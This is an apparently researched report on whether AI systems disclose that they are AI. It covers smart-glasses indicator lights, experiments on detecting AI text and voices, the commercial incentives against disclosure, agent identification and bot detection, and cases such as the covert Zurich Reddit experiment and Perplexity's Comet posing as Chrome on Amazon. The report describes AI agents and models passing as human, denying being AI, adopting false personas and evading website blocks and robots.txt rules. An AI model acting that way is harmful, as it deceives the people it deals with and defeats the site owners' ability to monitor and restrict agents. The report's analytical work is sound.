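These rates may not apply to glasses. Someone talking to a wearer looks at the wearer's face, perhaps for minutes, and Meta's light blinks throughout a video recording, so that person might notice the light more often than Portnoff's participants did. A good test would count how many people in different positions notice the light without knowing what the study is about. No such count for current camera glasses appears to be public.

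Anecdotes suggest that few people notice the signal. Brian Chen of *The New York Times* took about 200 photos and videos with Meta's glasses in public and reported that nobody seemed to look at the light. Pixel Envy's *Meta’s Ray-Bans Are Alarming for Privacy in Private Spaces, Not in Public* replies that this shows little about glasses in particular, because its writer has taken thousands of photos in public with a conspicuous digital camera and people didn't notice that either. The criticism is fair because Chen had nothing to compare the glasses with. The writer's experience also weakens the common claim that a raised camera reliably warns the people around it.

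Research on computer security warnings gives some support to Meta's worry that people would stop noticing a light that blinked during every AI request. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) scanned people's brains as they looked at warnings. The visual response dropped sharply the second time the same warning appeared, but warnings that changed their appearance held attention longer. A manufacturer worried about habituation could therefore vary the signal instead of switching it off. People may also need to see a new kind of light many times to learn what it means.

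### Bystanders who are busy or looking away

Bukhari, Sajid and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Privacy Indicators in Extended Reality*, asked what would work for "situationally impaired" bystanders, meaning people who miss a signal because they are distracted, facing away or wearing headphones, for example. Four pairs of researchers sketched ideas, which the team combined into five designs for headsets and glasses:

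- a screen on the front of the device that says it is recording
- a front screen that shows the live picture and the faces captured in the past minute
- an alert on every phone nearby
- an alert only on the phone of a bystander whom the wearer looks at while recording
- a light and a tone that grow stronger when the device detects a bystander

Seven students then read descriptions of the designs and rated how useful each would be in eight situations. In half of these, the bystander was absorbed in something, such as an exam, a form at the bank or a game of volleyball. The students gave low ratings to the two designs that relied only on a screen, and rated the alert triggered by the wearer's gaze the most useful in six of the eight situations. They found the growing light and tone intrusive when they imagined paying attention, but ranked this design higher when they imagined being distracted.

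This is weak evidence about whether people notice signals, because the students only imagined seeing or missing one. Bukhari and colleagues calculated that they needed 28 participants for a proper statistical test but recruited seven, and they treat the results as preliminary. The favourite design would also fail to alert a person recorded at the edge of the camera's view if the wearer never looked directly at them.

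### What wearers and bystanders say about the light

Larger studies have asked people what they think of the light. *Mind the Gap* surveyed 293 bystanders and 232 wearers in China. The "wearers" included potential buyers, and fewer than a quarter had ever used camera glasses. 41% of the bystanders and 35% of the wearers considered the light sufficient. About four in ten bystanders chose each of four criticisms: the light is too small, invisible in bright surroundings, meaningless to people who don't know about it, and easy to block.

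When asked which other notifications they would like, only 6% of bystanders and 19% of wearers said that lights alone were enough. Many people who had called the light sufficient must therefore have wanted something more, perhaps because survey respondents can ask for an extra safeguard without giving anything up. Sound was the most popular addition, supported by 72% of bystanders and 59% of wearers. Meta's glasses make a shutter sound that the wearer can hear, but the company says it isn't practical to make it audible at a distance.

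The two groups disagreed more about who should inform bystanders. Among bystanders, 41% wanted a notification on their phone, compared with 25% of wearers. Wearers preferred to tell people in person (60%, against 35% of bystanders). A spoken warning is friendlier, but a wearer who wants to film secretly will not give one. Bystanders also wanted more say over whether wearers share recordings, and more requests for consent beforehand, than wearers were willing to accept. The gap was widest for strangers in a gym.

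Depending on the place, between 52% and 80% of bystanders said they would avoid the camera if they encountered someone recording with smart glasses. These figures apply only to bystanders who have noticed the recording. Every participant had just read an introduction with photographs of the indicator light and an explanation of its meaning, so the survey doesn't measure how many people would recognise it in the street. More than 80% had a degree, which may also make them better informed than the average passer-by.

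In an earlier study, *In Situ with Bystanders of Augmented Reality Glasses* (Denning, Dehlawi and Kohno, 2014), a researcher sat in cafés wearing a mock-up of the glasses, and the team interviewed 31 people nearby. Most were either indifferent or negative. These mixed reactions suggest that some people who say in a survey that they would take action might do nothing in a café, although norms may also have changed since 2014.

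*Mind the Gap* also had ten experienced users and ten researchers or designers rate 12 ways of protecting bystanders. The users rated the effectiveness of a ring of lights around the camera at 5.7 out of 7 on average, while the researchers and designers rated it at 3.9. Yet 80% of both groups chose it for busy public places, where asking everyone for permission seemed impractical. Glasses that broadcast their status to nearby phones, much like the PAISA cameras, scored 5.05 for privacy protection but only 3.45 for social acceptability. One user said of a screen on the front of the glasses, "It affects appearance so much I wouldn't buy it." A manufacturer that makes its signal more noticeable may therefore lose sales to one that doesn't.

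Another user asked, "What's the point of awareness? I know, but can I stop it?" Some researchers have responded with designs that don't depend on the bystander noticing a signal. *See Me If You Can* (2026) describes glasses that protect bystanders by default and restore a person's image only with that person's consent. Its interviews with 18 wearers and bystanders are about how people perceive such a system, so they don't show whether it would work in a crowd.

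### What wearers see from behind the camera

For *In Focus, Out of Privacy*, Bhardwaj, Ponticello and colleagues (2024) asked 15 people to keep a 14-day diary about wearing Meta's Ray-Ban Stories, then interviewed them. Six already used the glasses and nine were new to them. The wearers considered the light ineffective and thought the glasses' ordinary appearance hid the technology from people who didn't know about it. They felt that protecting bystanders had become their responsibility, which they found a burden. New wearers were more critical than existing ones, so experience may make wearers less concerned about a problem that bystanders still have. *Mind the Gap* also found that wearers who knew the glasses better worried less about privacy, but bystanders did not.

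The wearers wanted a conspicuous signal so that people would know when they were recording, but they also wanted a less noticeable one so that they wouldn't attract attention. The second wish gives even an honest wearer a reason to accept a weak light. However, the study concerns the 2021 glasses, which had a smaller light than later models.

According to Bukhari and colleagues, participants in a study by Koelle, Wolf and Boll (2018), *Beyond LED status lights*, strongly preferred a physical shutter to a light because a covered lens gave them more assurance that the camera wasn't filming. This preference concerns which signal people trust once they have looked, so it doesn't show whether a passer-by would notice a tiny shutter more often than a tiny light.

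A bystander has to recognise the glasses before the signal can help. In a Security.org survey of Americans reported by ConsumerAffairs (2026), 72% worried about wearable cameras secretly recording them in public, but only 20% were very confident that they could recognise smart glasses with cameras. The survey measured confidence, not ability, and Security.org is a commercial site that reviews security products. *The connected gaze* (Bruna, 2026), a set of interviews for the EDPB with 15 non-users and seven users, deliberately included rural people and people with less education, and found that people's grasp of the glasses was very unequal. Studies that recruit students and graduates probably overestimate how many bystanders understand the light.

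### Telling an AI from a human without a signal

A missing disclosure does more harm if people can't easily recognise AI by themselves. Jones and Bergen (2025) tested whether they can in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. Each participant exchanged typed messages with a human and an AI at the same time for five minutes, then decided which was the human. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was instructed to behave like a particular kind of young person, participants chose it over the actual human 73% of the time. They chose Meta's Llama 3.1, given the same instruction, 56% of the time, which is close to chance.

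Without the instruction to play a person, GPT-4.5 passed as human only 36% of the time. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, passed 23% of the time. GPT-4.5's ability to pass as human therefore depended heavily on a short instruction that any deployer could write. Similarly, a single instruction was enough to stop models from disclosing that they were AI.

The participants knew that one of their two partners was an AI, and they could compare it with a human. The dental receptionist has only one caller, no particular reason to be suspicious and a waiting room full of patients. Like the laptop users, the participants were better placed than most bystanders, yet many still chose wrongly. The models in the test are also much less capable than those companies offer now.

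People do little better with voices. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) found that listeners recognized AI-generated voices as AI only about 60% of the time. Lavan and colleagues (2025) reported that listeners judged 58% of cloned voices to be human, compared with 62% of real ones. If one in five callers is an AI and the receptionist judges voices as Lavan's listeners did, a caller who sounds human to her has a 19% chance of being an AI, and one who sounds artificial has only about a 22% chance.

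People struggle to recognize AI-written text partly because they look for the wrong clues. Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2023), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, showed 4,600 people personal profiles like those on dating and job sites. Participants told human from AI profiles correctly 50% to 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They took contractions, the word "I" and mentions of family as signs of a human writer, but a model can easily produce all of these.

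Practice can make people much better at recognizing AI writing. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) asked people who often use AI for writing to judge whether 300 articles were written by humans or AI. The majority verdict of five such people was wrong about only one article, even though some of the AI articles had been altered to disguise them. People who seldom used AI did little better than chance. This is the best evidence that humans can detect AI unaided, but the experts had whole articles and time to study them. Someone who gets a three-line email or a phone call has much less material to judge, and most bystanders are not experts.

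### What deployers lose by disclosing

Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) ran the best-known experiment on disclosure, reported in *Machines vs. Humans*, with a financial services company that was phoning customers with a sales offer. They randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to a call from a human or a voice chatbot. When the chatbot didn't say what it was, it sold as much as experienced staff and four times as much as inexperienced staff. When it disclosed at the start of the call that it was a chatbot, the purchase rate fell by almost 80%.

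Customers who knew they were talking to a machine were curt and ended the call sooner. They also considered it less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although it followed the same script whether or not they were told. Luo and colleagues regard this as prejudice against machines, since the chatbot was objectively competent. But the drop in sales can also be read as showing how much the information mattered to customers. Many apparently didn't want to buy a financial product from a machine, and without disclosure the company would have made those sales because the customers didn't know they were talking to one.

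Sales fell less when the chatbot disclosed later in the process that it was a bot. EU law doesn't allow this delay because it requires disclosure at the start, when sales fell the most.

Disclosure can also reduce cooperation outside sales. Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) had people play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which both players do well if they cooperate but each is tempted to cheat. Some played with a human and others with a bot, and the researchers told some of them the truth about their partner and misled the rest. Bots presented as human got more cooperation than humans did. This advantage disappeared when players knew they were facing a bot, and their distrust persisted even as the bot kept cooperating.

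The effect extends to emotional support. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) found that AI-written messages made people feel more "heard" than human-written ones, but that people felt less heard once they knew a message came from an AI. Rubin and colleagues (2025) ran nine studies with more than 6,000 participants, in which an AI wrote the responses and only the stated author changed. People rated the responses as more empathetic when they believed a human had written them. They also rated a supposedly human response lower if they suspected that the writer had used AI, so leaving out the label doesn't fully protect a deployer from lower ratings.

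*The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) found in 13 experiments that people also trusted someone less when that person disclosed using AI as a tool for their work, for example in grading or advertising. Rewording the disclosure or making it compulsory did not remove the effect.

The company behind a phone agent therefore has a strong motive to hide the signal, even if it has no wish to defraud anyone. If it discloses, it may lose most of its sales to a competitor that doesn't. In the EU, the provider must make the agent identify itself, but the extra sales from not disclosing go to the deployer. A company that is willing to disclose as long as its competitors do too has good reason to want the rule enforced against them.

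### When disclosure costs little or helps

Other experiments found no such penalty. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies. They told some participants that the author was an expert AI, told others that it was a human expert, and gave the rest no author. The messages moved opinions by nearly 10 percentage points on average, and the label made no significant difference. Almost everyone who saw a label believed it, so inattention doesn't explain the result. The word "expert" may have made the AI more credible than a plain label would.

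This is good for honest campaigns that use AI, but less so for anyone who hopes labels will protect voters from manipulation, because people may read and understand a label and still be persuaded. A disclosure lets people discount a message, but whether they do seems to depend on what they want from the other party. Readers can check a policy argument without caring who wrote it, but much of the value of sympathy, or of a promise to cooperate, depends on who offers it.

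Labels can also make people too sceptical. Altay and Gilardi (2024) showed news headlines, some labelled as AI-generated, to nearly 5,000 people in the US and UK. The label made people less likely to believe or share a headline, whether it was true or false and whether a human or an AI had written it. Labelling a headline as false had three times the effect. This supports Chan's worry that somebody could discredit a genuine message by marking it as AI-made.

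In customer service, disclosing that a chatbot is a chatbot can help the company using it. Mozafari, Weiger and Hammerschmidt's *Trust me, I'm a bot* (2022) found that disclosure reduced customers' trust when the matter was important to them. But when the chatbot failed to solve the problem, customers who knew it was a chatbot were more willing to stay with the company, perhaps because they expected less of it. Disclosure may therefore benefit companies with mediocre chatbots, though it is riskiest for those with the most convincing ones.

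Luo and colleagues also found that disclosure did less harm among customers with more experience of AI. Since far more people use AI now than in 2019, the 80% drop may no longer be typical of sales calls. Schilke and Reimann's results suggest that disclosure still does some harm, since even people who liked technology had somewhat less trust in those who disclosed using AI.

Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell further when somebody else exposed the use of AI than when people admitted it themselves, which is a strong reason to disclose anyway. How much this deters a company depends on its chances of being found out. If exposure reduces trust twice as much as disclosure does, a company still keeps more trust on average by hiding its use of AI whenever the chance of exposure is below one half. The chance is probably much lower on any single call by a phone agent that most listeners can't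 tell from a human and that denies being an AI when asked. But over thousands of calls, one recording by a suspicious customer is enough to expose the company.

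## Measurements of how many deployed agents identify themselves

Researchers at Cambridge, MIT, Harvard and other universities compile the AI Agent Index, the most detailed public count of developers' practices. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) reviewed 30 agents as they stood on 31 December 2025. For 21 of the agents, they found no documentation that the agent discloses by default that it is an AI.

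### What the AI Agent Index counted

The team started with 95 candidate agents. It kept those that can do most of a task by themselves, change things in the outside world and handle many kinds of work. Each also had to be usable without programming skills and either be widely searched for or come from a major developer. The final list has 12 chat assistants, five browser agents and 13 platforms on which businesses build their own agents.

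Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields about each agent, and a second person checked every entry. Some fields cover how the agent behaves towards websites, such as whether it follows robots.txt, a public file in which a site's owner lists the pages that automated visitors should avoid.

| What the documentation showed | Agents (of 30) |
|---|---|
| No documented default disclosure to users or third parties | 21 |
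| Can watermark the media it generates | 3 |
| Publishes a stable User-Agent name and its internet addresses | 7 |
| Uses a browser-like name and home or local addresses | 6 |
| Signs its web requests | 1 |
| States that its crawlers respect robots.txt | 6 |
| No clear statement on how it accesses websites | 16 |

A website can check the identity of the seven agents with published names and addresses. The six with browser-like names look like human visitors, and at least 17 agents belong to neither group.

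Staufer and colleagues summarise the first row as showing that most agents do not disclose that they are AI. This goes further than their evidence, because they read documents and did not test how the agents behave. An agent may disclose that it is AI even if no help page mentions this, or fail to do so even if a help page says it will. The team gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments, so a company's silence does not confirm that its entry is right.

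The first row also combines users with third parties. Someone who opens a chat assistant already knows it is an AI, so a missing notice matters much less to them than to a stranger who receives an email from it.

### Which operators sign requests

At the end of 2025, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent was the only agent that signed its requests. *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) reports that by September 2026, Amazon's service for running agents, Bedrock AgentCore, also signed its browser traffic. Google's agent signed some of its requests, using an implementation that Google calls experimental.

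Meta apparently also began signing some requests around 12 October. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Jérôme Segura of DataDome noticed signatures on requests from Muse, Meta's personal agent, and from one of Meta's crawlers. Meta had not announced the change. Until then, Muse had browsed and shopped for people without identifying itself to websites. Segura wrote that the number of signed requests was still "relatively small" and that websites therefore needed other ways to detect agents. DataDome benefits from that conclusion because it sells such detection, but Google also advises websites to use signatures only as a supplement to older checks.

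An operator may sign for one product but not another. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) lists OpenAI's Atlas browser among the agents that don't use the signing scheme, along with Perplexity's Comet and the open-source agents Browser Use and Skyvern.

There appears to be no public measurement of the share of all agent requests that carry a signature. The descriptions from Google and DataDome suggest that the share is far below 88%, the level at which a missing signature would be good evidence of a human visitor in the earlier example.

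A signature also helps only if somebody checks it. Cloudflare and Akamai, which handle traffic for many websites, both check signatures. However, Cloudflare counts traffic as verified only if the operator has registered its keys, which the draft standard does not require. Websites that rely on Cloudflare may therefore give little weight to a valid signature from an unregistered agent.

### How much traffic is automated, and how much declares itself

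Most figures on automated traffic come from companies that sell protection against bots, and the figures depend heavily on what each company counts. According to PPC Land, Cloudflare's data for June 2026 showed that automated systems made 57.4% of requests for web content. TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026) also uses Cloudflare's data, but puts bots at 35.5% of all web requests from July to September.

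The way browsers load pages probably explains part of the gap. Suppose a person and a crawler each open the same page. The person's browser also fetches 20 images and other files, while the crawler fetches only the text. The crawler makes half of the page requests but only one of the 22 total requests, or about 5%.

Both figures include search engines, price trackers and programs that check whether a website is online, so neither measures AI agents alone. Wang and colleagues cite a narrower Cloudflare figure, that AI bots made 8.7% of requests for web pages in 2025, but those bots include crawlers that collect training data.

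Fastly, another company that protects websites, divides bots by whether websites want them. The Manila Times' *Bots account for 29% of web traffic in Q3 2025, report says* (2026) reports that, by Fastly's count, wanted bots made up 3.56% of traffic that quarter and unwanted bots 25%. These figures don't measure how many bots identified themselves, because a crawler can give its real name and still be unwanted.

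DataDome's *The AI Agent Identity Crisis* reports that 80% of agents don't properly identify themselves and that 80% of websites don't verify agents' identities. Both numbers support the case for buying DataDome's product. A similar proportion of the agents in the Index, 23 of 30 (77%), don't publish both a stable name and their addresses. But that is a share of well-known products, and one popular agent may send more requests than all the others combined. Neither source establishes how often agents declare where their requests come from.

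### Whether declared bots follow websites' rules

A bot that identifies itself doesn't necessarily follow a website's instructions. *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers changed the robots.txt file on a website they monitored and compared how bots behaved under each version. In the first version, they asked bots to wait 30 seconds between pages. In the second, they told most bots to visit only a small part of the site, and in the third, they told most bots to stay away.

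AI search crawlers, which collect pages for AI-powered search engines, complied less as the rules became stricter. On a scale where 1 means full compliance, they scored 0.895 for waiting 30 seconds between pages, 0.673 for the limited access and 0.348 for the ban. The first score may overstate their compliance, because a crawler that visits only occasionally leaves 30 seconds between pages whether or not it has read the rule. The researchers therefore also measured how often bots waited that long without being asked to.

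*Do AI Assistants Fetch Empty Pages More?* (2026) notes that these scores cover only bots that identified themselves, so they don't measure the behavior of bots that hide their identity. The scores may also be unfair to some honest operators. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) describes earlier research in which AI bots complied moderately well and some apparent violations came from impostors using another bot's name. A signature would let a website distinguish the real crawler from impostors.

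Agents that act for a user seem to follow robots.txt rules less than crawlers do. Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues sent six web agents to test sites whose robots.txt disallowed bots, and none of the agents stayed out (*On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, 2026). Some developers argue that an agent fetching a page for a person is acting as that person, so rules written for crawlers don't apply to it. This argument is reasonable when the person could have opened the page anyway, but it is a weaker reason for hiding that the visitor is an agent, because a website can't decide how to treat agents it can't identify.

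### Recognising agents that do not declare themselves

Staufer says in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* that website operators can no longer distinguish between human visitors, legitimate agents and bots that copy content. Several experiments suggest that operators could do so, at least under controlled conditions, because agents type, scroll and click differently from people, and their software connects to websites in recognisable ways.

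For FP-Agent, Wang and colleagues built a test website where seven browsing agents booked a flight, shopped and posted in a forum, about 1,000 times each. Fifty-six students did the same tasks. A program trained on both groups' behaviour then identified the visitors in sessions it had not seen, with an F1 score of 0.9994 out of 1. F1 combines how many members of a group a program finds with how often it is right when it reports one.

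When the researchers tested the program on a task it had not been trained on, its score fell to between 0.63 and 0.80. Adding technical details about each visitor's browser raised the score to between 0.93 and 0.97. A dental practice's booking form is a new task for any detector trained elsewhere, so scores on unfamiliar tasks are a better guide to how well one would work there.

The researchers also tried Cloudflare's free tools for blocking AI bots. The tools completely blocked only one of the seven agents, Manus, probably because it identifies itself. The other six finished their tasks. The researchers didn't test Cloudflare's paid products or its competitors' tools.

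Some detectors miss agents because they can only label visitors as human or bot. Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) trained four such detectors in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*. Three of them labeled between 30.0% and 39.1% of agent sessions as human. The fourth caught every agent, but the researchers considered its method brittle. When they added "agent" as a third label, the detectors they retrained made no errors on agents.

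That perfect result comes from a single agent, Claude controlling a Chrome browser. The human data also came from people solving CAPTCHAs, while Claude filled in forms, read pages and did other tasks, so the detectors may have learned partly to tell the tasks apart. FP-Agent avoided this problem by giving students and agents the same tasks.

In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) also gave people, crawlers and six agents the same instructions. By combining network data with behaviour, they identified every type of visitor with 100% accuracy on their own test site. After only three requests, the F1 score was just above 0.60. A website may have to rely on this less accurate identification to stop an agent before it submits a short form. Fayolle and colleagues could likewise distinguish all six of their agents from humans and from one another.

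These studies provide less evidence on how often a detector would mistake a person for an agent. FP-Agent's final test included only about 109 human sessions. Even if the program classified all of them correctly, the true error rate for people could be almost 3%. Suppose agents make 10 of every 1,000 visits to a website, and a detector catches all of them but also flags 3% of the 990 human visits. It would flag about 40 visits in total, about 30 of them by people. People who navigate by keyboard or let software fill in their forms may be especially likely to be flagged, and a study of undergraduates may include few of them.

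Behavioural detection also requires a website to monitor all its visitors. Kang and colleagues cite research on 150,000 people in which visitors lost 78% to 85% of their anonymity within the first minute of a browsing session. People with no connection to AI would lose some privacy so that the website could find other people's agents. A signature reveals nothing about human visitors, but it works only if the agent's operator cooperates.

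Recognising an agent doesn't reveal who sent it, and even identifying the underlying model is difficult outside the laboratory. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) assumed that a website already knew its visitor was an agent and tried to identify which of 14 models was controlling it. Their best F1 score for a model was 96%. But when they changed the software that connected the models to the browser, a detector trained on the old software did little better than guessing. Detection of models not seen in training was also poor, with scores above 0.60 for most models and lower for some, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Lugoloobi and colleagues regard identification as a security risk for users, because a malicious website could choose an attack that works on that model.

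### Labels that the deployer can switch off

In chats, emails and calls, the deployer often decides whether people see a disclosure. Fin, a customer-service agent from the software company Intercom, can show an "AI Agent" label next to its name in chats. According to Fin's help page in November 2025, the label was on by default for deployers who started using Fin before 30 July 2025 and off by default for those who started later. Any deployer could change the setting.

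Fin might still identify itself without the label. At the same time, the company added an opening message to its templates in which Fin introduces itself as an AI agent. New customers' chats began with this disclosure instead of showing one beside every message, unless the customer edited it out. Someone returning to a long conversation might miss the opening message, but a label beside each message would still be visible.

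Fin's terms make its customers responsible for informing people. The company recommends using the label, the opening message or both. It reports that in its own tests the message raised customer satisfaction and did not significantly change how many conversations Fin resolved. The page reporting these tests gives no figures, but the result suggests that disclosure does less harm when people want help than when they receive a sales call, as in Luo and colleagues' experiment.

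These settings date from nine months before Article 50 began to apply in August 2026, so they don't show how Fin treats EU customers now. Help pages from around that date show that two other vendors made opposite choices. On 3 August, Conduit's *AI Disclosure* cited Article 50 but stated that the disclosure setting is off until the customer turns it on. With the setting on, Conduit signs the first message in each run of AI replies, and its voice agents introduce themselves as AI at the start of a call. Customers can write their own wording, but it must mention AI and can't deny that an AI wrote the message.

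OfficeRnD, which sells software for managing shared offices, turns disclosure on by default for its AI sales agent. *Manage AI transparency disclosure*, a company help page by Marinov from 31 July, says that organisations operating in the EU can't turn it off. Some others can, if they confirm that the agent won't deal with people in the EU or California and accept liability for breaking transparency laws.

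OfficeRnD locks the disclosure setting based on where the customer operates, not where the recipient lives. If an American company switches off disclosure and its agent emails somebody in Spain, the recipient's only protection is the company's promise. The lock is still stronger protection than an optional setting, because an EU business can't hide the AI by mistake or under pressure to sell more.

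These three help pages show that not every vendor had turned disclosure on by default when Article 50 took effect. They don't show how common each default is or how many customers change it. The provider is the one who must make an agent identify itself, so a vendor that leaves the choice to its EU customers is taking a legal risk, whatever its terms say about responsibility.

### Hidden agents and different definitions

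Undetected agents inflate the measured share of agents that identify themselves. Suppose 100 agents visit a dental practice's website in a month. Forty identify themselves, a detector recognises another 20, and the remaining 40 pass as patients. The practice would conclude that 40 of 60 agents (67%) identify themselves, when the true share is 40%.

Researchers can correct for the undeclared agents a detector misses if they know what share it catches. If it catches a third, 20 detections imply about 60 undeclared agents. Researchers could estimate that share by sending their own agents to the website, but the estimate would apply only if those agents resembled the ones that normally visit. Agents that work inside a person's own browser are particularly hard to count. Loosemore (2026) warns in *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for public services and businesses, that software doing the clicking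 may look to a service like an ordinary logged-in customer.

The studies also count different things as agents. The AI Agent Index counts general-purpose products and leaves out those that only write code or analyse legal documents. Wang and colleagues count products that operate a browser, and treat a chatbot that only fetches a page to answer a question as a type of crawler. Lugoloobi and colleagues count two models running in the same software as two agents. A company could therefore have one agent in the Index and several in a traffic study, so dividing a count from one source by a total from another would give a meaningless percentage.

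All the traffic figures come from websites, which log every request they receive. A dental practice's phone system may record only the caller's number and the length of the call, which would make it hard for the practice to count AI callers that don't identify themselves.

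## Cases in which people did or did not learn that AI was active

An agent that hides well can escape notice both in traffic logs and in conversation. Between November 2024 and March 2025, University of Zurich researchers posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people explain an opinion and invite others to change their minds. The researchers did not disclose that the comments were AI-written, although the forum bans undisclosed AI content.

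### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

The AI accounts posted 1,783 comments over about four months, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. The researchers measured how persuasive the AI was by counting "deltas", which the person who starts a discussion on the forum can award to commenters who change that person's view. Willison notes in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* that the researchers reviewed the comments before posting them.

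Some accounts used invented identities. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), citing the forum's moderators, lists a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. An AI label would have shown that these identities were false.

Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users* reports that the researchers wrote in an unpublished draft that users "never raised concerns" that AI might have written the comments. They also estimated that the AI was three to six times more persuasive than human commenters. The lack of complaints is imperfect evidence that nobody was suspicious, since a person who suspects a bot may stop replying.

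Reddit's software caught more of the experiment's accounts than its users did. Administrata's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, a repost of 404 Media's reporting, says that automated spam filters eventually shadowbanned 21 of the 34 accounts, hiding their posts without telling the account holders. That leaves 13, the number the research group gave in its own post, according to heise online's *Unwanted AI experiment on Reddit*. But a spam filter can catch an account without detecting AI, and a shadowban doesn't notify people who have already read the comments.

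The forum's users learned that AI had been active because the researchers admitted using it. The team told the moderators as a disclosure step in the study, and the moderators told the users on 26 April 2025. The researchers argued that the topic was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. The moderators replied that OpenAI had studied persuasion using data from the forum without experimenting on people who hadn't consented. The Swiss bioethicist Samia Hurst says in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) that researchers must inform participants about risks even when the risks are low.

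Reddit banned the accounts and announced "formal legal demands", as 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports. No lawsuit over the experiment appears to be public. Retraction Watch found that the researchers did not follow recommendations from the university's ethics committee. The university formally warned the principal investigator and promised stricter reviews. It said the researchers had decided on their own not to publish the results, according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025). California's bot law would have done little for the forum's users, because the accounts weren't selling anything or seeking votes.

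### Amazon and Perplexity's shopping agent

The assistant built into Perplexity's Comet browser can log in to a user's Amazon account, look for products and buy them. Amazon is a bystander in this case because only the user chose the agent. According to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves, for example in the User-Agent header, and to stay on the public parts of the site.

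Kaba (2025) alleged in *Demand to Cease and Desist*, a letter written on Amazon's behalf, that Amazon found Perplexity's Comet agent in its store in early August 2025, presenting itself as Google's Chrome browser. Amazon asked Perplexity to identify the agent, and Perplexity refused. Amazon then blocked the agent, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a new version that got around the block. Amazon sued in November.

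That is one side's account, but other sources support parts of it. The AI Agent Index found no documentation that Comet identifies itself to people or websites, and it cites outside reports that Comet uses the same User-Agent name as Chrome. *Tool or Intruder?* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, states that Perplexity declined to use a name that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant.

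Amazon argues that a shop has to know when an agent is active so it can monitor the agent and restrict it if it puts customers' data at risk or makes shopping worse. In a public statement, Amazon compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which deal openly with the restaurants they order from. According to *Amazon sends legal threats to Perplexity over agentic browsing*, Perplexity argues that an agent following a user's instructions has the "same permissions" as that user, which implies that it need not identify itself. In court, Perplexity compared its assistant to a browser feature that fills in a customer's address. Amazon answered that Perplexity's servers send the assistant instructions for navigating the store, so Perplexity is responsible for what the assistant does, according to the law firm ZwillGen.

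Perplexity's argument defends the agent's access better than its disguise. A friend sent to collect a parcel may have every right to it and still have to give a name at the counter. Amazon's argument is also weak in one respect, because Amazon wants agents to identify themselves partly so that it can turn them away. Perplexity has accused Amazon of protecting the advertising it shows shoppers. An operator that expects a website to block any agent that identifies itself has a reason not to send the signal, and a technical standard for signing requests doesn't remove that reason.

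A district court sided with Amazon on 9 March 2026 and ordered Perplexity to keep the agent out of customers' accounts. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western US, paused the order before it took effect (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026) and overturned it on 4 August. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, applies to whoever "accesses" a computer without authorisation. According to McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), the judges held that Comet's assistant is a tool and not a person, and that the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's servers. They also worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users to criminal liability. On 10 September, the court rejected another attempt by Amazon to keep the agent out (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again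 Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

The Ninth Circuit ruled only on the meaning of "access" and left other legal claims open, so it did not decide that agents may hide. It added in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users. The duty to identify the agent could therefore fall on customers who accepted those terms, even though Perplexity designs the information Comet sends websites about itself. In comments published with McCarthy's post, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, warns that people could face serious legal risks if they had to check for permission before visiting every website.

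On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies more on contract law. In it, Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted, according to Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. No ruling on this accusation appears to be public. On the evening of 20 September, Amazon had started blocking Meta's agent Muse, which Amazon said also failed to identify itself. Muse began signing some of its requests about three weeks later, but there is no public evidence that the block was the reason.

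### Meeting notetakers and people who are not customers

An AI notetaker records a video meeting, transcribes it and writes a summary. The host usually turns it on, so the other participants are bystanders. According to Morrison Foerster's *Wiretapping Theories Reach AI Notetakers*, whether and when they are notified depends on the platform and its settings. Some systems let any participant pause the transcription, while others leave the controls to the host or subscriber.

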